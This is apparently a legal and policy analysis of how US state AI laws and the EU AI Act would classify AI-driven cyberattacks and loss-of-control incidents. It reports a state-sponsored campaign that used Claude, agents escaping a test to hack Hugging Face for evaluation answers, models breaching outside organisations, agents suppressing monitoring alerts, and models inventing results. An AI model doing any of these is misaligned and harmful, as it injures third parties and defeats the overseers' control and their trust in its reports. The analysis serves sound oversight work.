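The best-documented example of the fourth case is a campaign that Anthropic described in its November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

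Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. They selected the targets and decided whether to move on to more intrusive stages and what data to take. The model sometimes exaggerated or invented its results, so someone also had to check them. Some outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested.

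The 80 to 90% figure does not show that the model acted without meaningful oversight, because the clause does not depend on who did most of the work. If a model took 10,000 actions in a campaign and a person made five decisions, the person would account for about 0.05% of the total, but could have stopped the campaign at any of those five points by saying no. Many managers do an equally small share of the work they supervise.

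The operators' knowledge at each point matters more. They had chosen the victims and knew they were directing a break-in, so when they allowed the model to go further, they were approving the conduct that makes this a cyberattack. On Anthropic's account, the operators' decisions were probably meaningful intervention, which would put the campaign outside the autonomous-conduct clause.

There is, however, a reasonable argument that the operators had no meaningful oversight between decisions, because the model worked too fast for anyone to follow and they could not have reviewed each intrusion technique it tried. If the model had attacked an organisation they had not chosen, their earlier approvals would not have covered it. The clause might then apply to that attack but not to the rest of the campaign.

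The result would also change if the operators had done less. An attack in which someone named 30 targets, left the model alone and collected the stolen data a week later should fall within the clause, because the attacker only set a goal and received the output. No particular number of decisions separates the two cases, because one informed decision just before the harmful act can be more meaningful oversight than six at the beginning.

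Anthropic's staff eventually banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. This intervention could not count as supervision of the earlier intrusions, but it showed that a developer can detect an attack directed by a customer, at least when the model runs on the developer's servers.

SB 53 was not yet in force at the time of GTG-1002, so the campaign is only a hypothetical test of the law's wording. Anthropic did not report deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and the copied secrets would be hard to value. A similar campaign aimed at destruction could exceed the threshold, but the few decisions made by its operators might be enough to keep it outside the definition.

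### Does the clause reward nominal supervision?

One objection to the clause is that it gives companies a reason to have a person nominally approve an agent's actions. If a little supervision takes a disaster outside the definition, a company gains more from appearing to supervise the agent than from making it safer.

If courts read "meaningful" as data-protection authorities have read similar words, a button that an employee presses every 12 seconds would not count as meaningful oversight. Catastrophic risk also covers what might foreseeably happen across all the ways people use a model, so a developer cannot rule out unsupervised use by adding a button that customers can switch off. If customers run a million agent sessions a month and supervise 98% of them properly, 20,000 sessions are still unsupervised, and the developer has to consider what the model could do in those.

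The objection is stronger in two situations. In the first, a developer uses a model only inside the company and controls every run. It could assign an engineer to each run and then treat cyberattacks by the model as supervised, even if the engineer had 40 other runs to watch. In the second, a disaster has already happened and the developer has to classify it. The developer could cite a record of approvals as evidence of oversight, and outsiders would struggle to show that nobody had read the requests.

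Both problems would be smaller if New York's financial department or a court required evidence that the person had time to assess the conduct and understood it. A fixed limit on approvals per hour would be easier to enforce, but it would be a poor test because 500 simple requests may need less thought than one complicated script.

### Leaving human crime to existing law

Another objection is that the clause leaves out attacks that people direct. This is a serious objection because the gap remains even if everyone reads "meaningful" in the same sensible way. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that could come from malicious use and malfunctions, but the definition excludes much of the malicious use. The clause covers only attackers who leave an agent to make its own mistakes, even though a competent attacker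 who keeps control of the agent may be more dangerous.

The main argument for a narrow clause is that criminal law can already punish the first attacker. When an agent attacks a company that nobody told it to attack, there may be no person with a guilty mind to prosecute. On this view, the new law covers cases that criminal law cannot.

The RAISE Act fits this division of labour fairly well. In the New York State Senate's text, section 1424 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a narrow definition does not protect an attacker or prevent a victim from suing under ordinary law. Section 1427 also allows a large developer to argue that another person is responsible for the harm. Developers are also right that a hacker's requests can look like a security professional's, so they will never recognise every criminal customer.

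This would be a strong argument if the state laws made developers liable for whatever an attacker did, but they mostly require safety plans and incident reports. Prosecuting an attacker produces neither, and it happens after the damage. It may never happen if the attacker works for a foreign government, as Anthropic believed GTG-1002 did.

The legislature could remove the oversight test for cyberattacks but still require that the model itself engage in the attack. This broader clause would cover a campaign like GTG-1002's if it caused enough damage, but not a model that only explained a security flaw to a hacker. The oversight test could stay for murder, assault, extortion and theft, where a person who closely directs a model is more like an ordinary criminal using a new tool.

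## What the state definition obliges developers to do

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, publish most of that description, and report certain incidents to the state. Neither law prohibits a developer from releasing a highly autonomous model or limits how long an agent may work unsupervised.

### Where the definition matters

| Duty | Who has it | How it depends on catastrophic risk |
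|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | The framework must cover thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the safeguards that go with them |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Only large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk |
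| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident depend on it |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it; large developers must also be truthful about following their frameworks |

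The duties therefore don't cover risks that the definition leaves out. A cyberattack in which a hacker approves every step the model takes is probably outside the autonomous-conduct clause, so a developer could omit that risk from its framework without breaking either law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers it anyway. The framework also summarises how the company follows the EU's Code of Practice, which treats cyber offence as a systemic risk whether or not anyone supervises the model.

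Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds. California requires the developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two requirements as identical, and they probably are for a developer that writes a thorough framework. A developer that wrote only "we consider autonomy case by case" would have a harder time defending itself in New York.

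A basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer doesn't have to state how long the model can work alone or which tools it can use, unless this comes up in a large developer's summary of its risk assessments.

The ban on misleading statements also applies to blog posts and interviews. If a company announced that its staff reviewed every risky action by its internal agents when nobody did, that could be a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

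### A company can bind itself

A large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding whether to deploy a model, but the company still makes that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in late 2025 that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even when it finds a substantial one in a model already in use.

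The company's own framework can fill part of this gap. In its framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so deploying such a model without those safeguards could lead to a penalty. But the company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

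New York prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but does not cover what the model can do.

### Internal use

Developers often use their most capable agents internally before releasing them, but a transparency report is not due until deployment. Both laws partly cover this period. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

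For example, a company might have agents write software for its next model while an automated monitor blocks dangerous commands. An agent that learns to split a forbidden command into three harmless-looking ones has circumvented an oversight mechanism, even if no person was watching and it has not yet caused harm outside the company. The developer then has to consider whether such an agent could cause harm on the scale the definition describes, for example by attacking a large cloud provider.

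Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office that implements the law must agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Neither law specifies how many assessments a developer must carry out or how thorough they must be, so a company that had done minimal testing would have little to report.

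OpenAI's framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight mechanisms. This looks narrower than the statute, which gives circumvention as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. For example, an agent could attack an outside company from OpenAI's computers without circumventing any monitor, if none was set up to detect such attacks. In the framework it published just before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that it reviews risks such as "oversight evasion" before extensive internal use, but it did not describe the review.

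### How developers turned the definition into thresholds

The published frameworks use quite different methods for the same statutory words.

| Framework | Unsupervised cyberattacks | Other crimes and evading control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Three capability tiers; the highest includes attacks without human intervention | Three tiers based on autonomy, deception and unauthorised action |
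| xAI, December 2025 | Benchmarks, but no numerical limit; relies on the model refusing harmful requests | A limit on dishonest answers |
| xAI, June 2026 | Benchmarks and attempts to bypass safeguards; no numerical limit | Behavioural tests, simulations and monitoring; no numerical limit |

OpenAI splits the autonomous-conduct clause between two categories. It puts cyberattacks under cyber offence, and murder, assault, extortion and theft under loss of control, together with evading the control of a developer or user.

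A model reaches OpenAI's top cyber tier if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. These criteria measure what a model could do without people, while the statutory clause covers what happens when nobody meaningfully oversees it. Using capability as a substitute is sensible because OpenAI can measure a model's abilities before release but can't know how closely each customer will supervise it.

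For loss of control, a tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps but falls short of human experts. A tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably avoid detection, including by people or programs that read its written reasoning. A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

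The tiers fit the control-evasion clause better than they fit the list of crimes. No tier describes a model that steals or extorts, and a model could do either without surpassing the best human experts. An agent with access to a bank's payment system might need only ordinary competence and poor supervision to steal.

OpenAI's summary of the harm threshold also differs slightly from the law. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", while the statute counts serious injuries as well. OpenAI presents this as an example of severe harm, so it may not have meant to exclude injuries, but an employee working only from the framework could miss an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed no one.

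xAI's December framework quotes the statutory definition in full. For loss of control, its one numerical limit was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A model that was dishonest in 49 of 100 cases would pass. For restricted questions about biology and chemistry, xAI allowed an answer rate below one in 20, a limit ten times stricter.

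Even a much lower limit on MASK would have been weak evidence about whether a model would evade control. Although deception can help a model escape monitoring, a model can also block a shutdown command openly. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its models to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. Refusals help against a criminal customer but do much less to stop an agent that breaks into a server as a shortcut in a legitimate task.

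xAI (2026) dropped the numerical limit in a framework dated 30 June. It instead describes behavioural evaluations, trials of agents in sandboxes, and monitoring after release. Watching an agent act in a simulated company is closer to the statutory clauses than asking it questions, so the methods improved. But outsiders have lost the one number they could check. The new document uses the EU Code's terms, does not mention California's law, and does not specify whether it replaces the December version. It refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out, although SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines its thresholds.

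Anthropic announced its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025. According to the announcement, the framework has capability tiers and covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Sabotage is a useful addition because an agent that quietly weakens a company's safety tests may never do anything that looks like a cyberattack or one of the four listed crimes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are separate from the companies' legal frameworks and can go further than them. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework", so a promise that appears only in the separate policy is probably not enforceable in the same way. A false public statement about keeping that promise could still break the law.

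### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act define the same four kinds of incident, each with different criteria.

| Incident | Does it depend on catastrophic risk? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or someone changing or copying them without permission | No | Death or bodily injury |
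| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes | Harm from the event, probably above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
| Loss of control of a model | No | Death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | Yes, it must show that the risk has materially increased | None |

The first and third kinds have a much lower casualty threshold than the definition of catastrophic risk. If an agent running a warehouse ignores a stop command and a machine breaks a worker's arm, the developer may have to report a loss of control, a term neither law defines. If the same agent destroys $300 million of stock but hurts nobody, the developer doesn't have to report it unless another category applies.

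This leaves out many autonomous cyberattacks. An unsupervised agent could break into a hospital group's payment system and cause $80 million of damage, and the developer would not have to report it, because the damage is too small for the second category and nobody is hurt. A European provider following the Code of Practice would normally have to report a serious breach like this within five days.

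Only the fourth kind can give the state a warning before anyone suffers harm. It covers deception of the developer, but not of customers. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour applies to a test that invites a model to disable its monitor, but probably not to an ordinary programming test in which the model unexpectedly falsifies its logs.

A falsified log is reportable only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the full definition of catastrophic risk applies here too. A model that hides a failed software test has deceived its developer, but that hardly shows it might cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. If the model hides an attempt to gain control of the company's servers, the developer would struggle to argue that the risk had not materially increased.

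### Deadlines and penalties

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
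| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such statement required | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees |

In New York, the reporting period can start well before an investigation ends. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer finds logs suggesting that it lost control of an agent and that someone was injured, and confirms this on 8 March. In New York, the report would be due by 4 March if the logs supported a reasonable belief that this had happened. California's SB 53 does not specify whether the developer "discovered" the incident when it found the logs or when it confirmed what happened, so the deadline there could be 16 March or 23 March, respectively.

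In New York, a developer that has made the 24-hour disclosure to the police must still report the incident to the state office within 72 hours, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein, point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face the main penalties in either state. A developer with $400 million in revenue has to report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. For a company just above the threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3% of turnover. New York's first version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

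### Changing the rules

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to conduct a yearly review of the definitions that determine who and what the law applies to. The review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not "catastrophic risk" or the list of critical safety incidents. Only the Legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

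The review still has plenty to do within those limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the training-compute threshold excluded the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American ones. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions that take control of it in something it reads, such as an email. A lower threshold could bring such models into scope, but it would not change what counts as catastrophic.

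New York's office has broader powers. In yearly reports beginning in January 2028, it can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. It can also make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to collect reports of unsupervised cyberattacks that cause less than $1 billion in damage, but it could not change the statutory definition by rule.

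### Transparency without verification

The main criticism of SB 53 is that nobody has to check whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also argued that a company could comply while announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks.

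That second claim may be slightly too strong. SB 53 requires a framework to address thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and the Attorney General could argue that a framework dismissing all three does not comply. Still, the law sets no minimum for any of them. xAI published a threshold as weak as one dishonest answer in two.

According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The watchdog could not fully check this, because SB 53 let it compare public documents but gave it no right to inspect OpenAI's internal tests, and only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

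California's whistleblower protections help somewhat, because employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks can report violations without retaliation. New York's law has no equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster.

Supporters of SB 53 saw transparency as a reasonable first step. A California State Assembly committee analysis (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety and accountability. In its endorsement, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. In a later post, it added that under the law, companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic also argued for flexible standards, because technical requirements fixed in a statute might stop making sense.

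This argument is quite strong for tests of autonomy, which change quickly. A 2025 statute requiring a particular honesty benchmark would have done little good by the end of 2026. Publication also lets outsiders find weak thresholds and compare companies. But the argument does not answer the objection about verification, because a law could let companies choose their tests and still require an independent check that they ran them.

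Anthropic and OpenAI have since called for rules that require more than disclosure. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers should test for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

Illinois's law, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further than those of the other two states by requiring an audit. An audit could establish whether a developer tested its agents as its framework describes, which the public cannot determine from a summary. It would be less useful if the framework itself were poor, because a company that faithfully applies a weak threshold would pass an audit that checks only compliance.

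### Federal preemption

Federal law can override all three state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

As of mid-November 2026, no federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The White House followed with recommendations to Congress in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's law as in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal framework.

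California's law could become the model for a federal one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, and Anthropic wanted Congress to adopt similar transparency rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed copying it at the federal level, partly because California can amend its laws every year while Congress may take years to update one. If Congress enacted only SB 53's duties and overrode state rules on the same subject, developers would probably no longer have to undergo Illinois's audits or meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

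## The agent incidents of 2026 tested against the laws

In mid-2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" describes these break-ins fairly well, but they caused far too little harm to meet the state laws' definition of a catastrophe. In the EU, the main dispute is whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

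### Three incidents

The best-known incident began during a test of how well two OpenAI models could exploit security flaws. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report by Hardwareluxx, dates the test to 9 July. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number at about 700 agents.

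OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its AI had been trying to get "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation". Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, or roughly one every 12 seconds for two and a half days.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. A July report by Anadolu Agency traced the breaches to April and named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

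The third incident is less well documented. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK, alleges more broadly that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

There were also many smaller incidents. The Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

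### Where the incidents fall outside "catastrophic risk"

Of the state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time. The New York and Illinois definitions would give the same result for a similar incident in 2027.

| Test in SB 53 | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model and developer | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
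| Listed kind of conduct | Cyberattack and evading control | Probably a cyberattack | Possibly a cyberattack |
| No meaningful human oversight | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually publish the training compute of their latest models, but both companies' leading models very likely used more than 10^26 operations. Some of these models were experimental, but an experimental version of a frontier model is normally a frontier model too under SB 53, because the law covers risks from a model's development and includes later fine-tuning in the compute total.

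The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of conduct listed in the laws. The agents left a closed network and broke into another company's servers for test answers, which would be a cyberattack if a person did it. They also evaded their developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the attack as evidence that agents can "work around technical controls".

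Anthropic's models had less to evade because the configuration error had already given them internet access. If a model mistook a real company's server for part of the exercise, Anthropic could argue that the intrusion was an accident rather than an attack. The Australian incident is harder to classify because the public accounts do not make clear whether it involved defeating a login or only opening a file that a website had exposed by mistake.

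The oversight test is easier to apply. OpenAI's staff chose the task and started the evaluation, but that does not mean they supervised the break-in. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents took actions "that no human directed", and according to the complaint, it claims it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Anthropic found its breaches by searching old test runs, which suggests that nobody recognised them at the time.

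All three incidents fall short of the harm the laws require. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and neither company has reported losses near the $1 billion threshold. Even a hypothetical $20 million bill for investigating and repairing the Hugging Face attack would be only a fiftieth of that. Combining all 80 of OpenAI's reported incidents would probably not meet the threshold either, because separate incidents do not count together.

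### Did California require a report?

An event short of a catastrophe can still be a critical safety incident, which a developer must report. Some early coverage suggested that SB 53 would cover attacks like these. Jacobs, in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, wrote that reportable incidents include crimes without human involvement, "such as autonomous cyberattacks". But such an attack is reportable only if it also meets the criteria for one of the four categories.

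The first category concerns access to a frontier model's weights and applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. Even if they had copied the weights of the company's best model, that alone would not have met the requirement. The second category requires a catastrophic risk to materialise, which did not happen.

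The third category, loss of control, requires death or injury as well as a loss of control. Its name sounds like an exact description of what OpenAI reported, but a company could repeatedly lose control of its agents without having to file a report in this category if nobody was hurt.

The fourth category covers deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if there are no casualties. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. OpenAI would have had to report the attack if, for example, the agents had falsified records to hide their escape and this deception showed that a much larger attack was more likely.

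A less well-known discovery fits the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that suppresses an alert keeps its developer from learning what it has done, which is close to the ordinary meaning of deception. If agents did this during normal work, the exception for evaluations would not apply either. OpenAI could still argue that the behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, but that would be a hard case to make so soon after the July attack.

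### Small incidents as evidence of a larger risk

The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm, so an incident can matter even if it did little damage. Before July, a developer might have described an unsupervised attack on an outside company as speculative. Afterwards, OpenAI would have to explain why similar agents could not cause far more damage at a payment processor or a hospital software supplier.

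The attack does not by itself prove that they could. Copying test answers takes different skills from destroying a bank's records and backups, and $1 billion is a great deal of damage. Still, OpenAI would find it hard to defend leaving the attack out of its risk summary to California for the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's review shows how easily a developer could miss this kind of evidence. Three breaches in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run had the same chance of a breach, a company that checked 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding one:

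1 − (1 − 3/140,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

The runs were not really alike, and a breach depended partly on the configuration error, so this is only a rough guide.

SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework regardless of the size of the harm. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. If any of those policies was part of the framework, enforcing that requirement looks more promising than arguing that the attack meets the law's definition of a catastrophe.

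### Is a model under test covered by EU law?

The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing before release does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather reliable data. The accidental escape of OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face does not fit that definition very well, though one could argue that the test moved into real-world conditions at that point.

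A Commission official made a different argument to Euronews, as relayed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents.

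The official's position seems narrower than the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, under which systemic-risk duties begin with a model's large pre-training run. Under the official's position, a provider's duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape had affected the market, when it was too late to prevent it. The guidelines avoid this problem but are harder to reconcile with the exclusion for testing.

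Some of the models may not raise this problem. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had not released one of its two models, which implies that it had released the other. OpenAI could reply that it was testing an experimental version without the usual safeguards. But if a provider could take a model outside the Act by running it without safeguards, the duty to assess risks from the model's development would mean little. The exclusion would help Anthropic most with the internal model and least with any model already on sale.

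### Would the incidents be serious under EU law?

The Hugging Face attack is probably the strongest candidate for a serious incident. The break-in lasted more than two days and should count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, which both companies signed. To meet the Act's stricter definition, the attack must also have caused, for instance, serious harm to property or an infringement of EU fundamental-rights rules, such as those on personal data. Whether Anthropic's breaches meet either definition depends on what its models saw or damaged in each organisation.

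The Australian incident seems to fall outside the definition. Health records are highly sensitive, but the definition refers to EU rules on fundamental rights. Unless the files contained data that EU law protects, or opening them caused another kind of serious harm, Australia's privacy laws would be more relevant. It is also hard to see any effect on the EU market.

The incidents would not change how the Commission classifies these models, which almost certainly exceed the compute threshold already, but they could help it interpret "level of autonomy and scalability" in Annex XIII. If 700 agents carried out the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, each took about 25 on average. The attack is therefore better evidence that many copies can work together than that one agent can complete a very long task alone, although Hugging Face may not have seen everything the agents did. The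 agents also ran without normal safeguards, which limits what the attack shows about the product that customers use.

The incidents are more directly useful for risk management. Agents have entered outside companies' networks several times, so providers can no longer treat this risk as merely hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have to update their Model Reports.

### The Commission's response

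On 31 July, after the companies' informal briefings, Commission officials said a more formal follow-up was possible, according to The Indian Express. According to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence".

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. Another set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, so it was unrelated to the incidents.

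On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel and told its members about loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Hardwareluxx reported more cautiously that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach.

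On 6 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also wants to know which models were involved. She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

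Victims have little part in this process. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover alleged breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. A separate channel takes complaints from companies that build their own systems on a provider's model, but apparently not from a company whose only connection to the model is that it was attacked.

### California's response

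Attorney General Rob Bonta has taken the strongest action so far. He opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times and in October according to IBTimes UK. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported on 30 September that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The complaint's first page lists two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Neither ground requires 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about how safe its testing was.

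He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than any penalty.

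OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards since July. As of 20 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

Incident reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may not know whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymised summaries each year from January 2027.

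The office also helped prepare proposals to change the law. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting, including to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November.

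The California proposal would shorten the deadline for developers to report critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also introduce licensed auditors and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. State officials could order a model's immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, adds that the developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

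None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Gaps or intended limits?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). His vetoed bill, SB 1047, might have covered it, because its rule on reporting unrequested autonomous behaviour required an increased risk of critical harm, but not casualties or deception.

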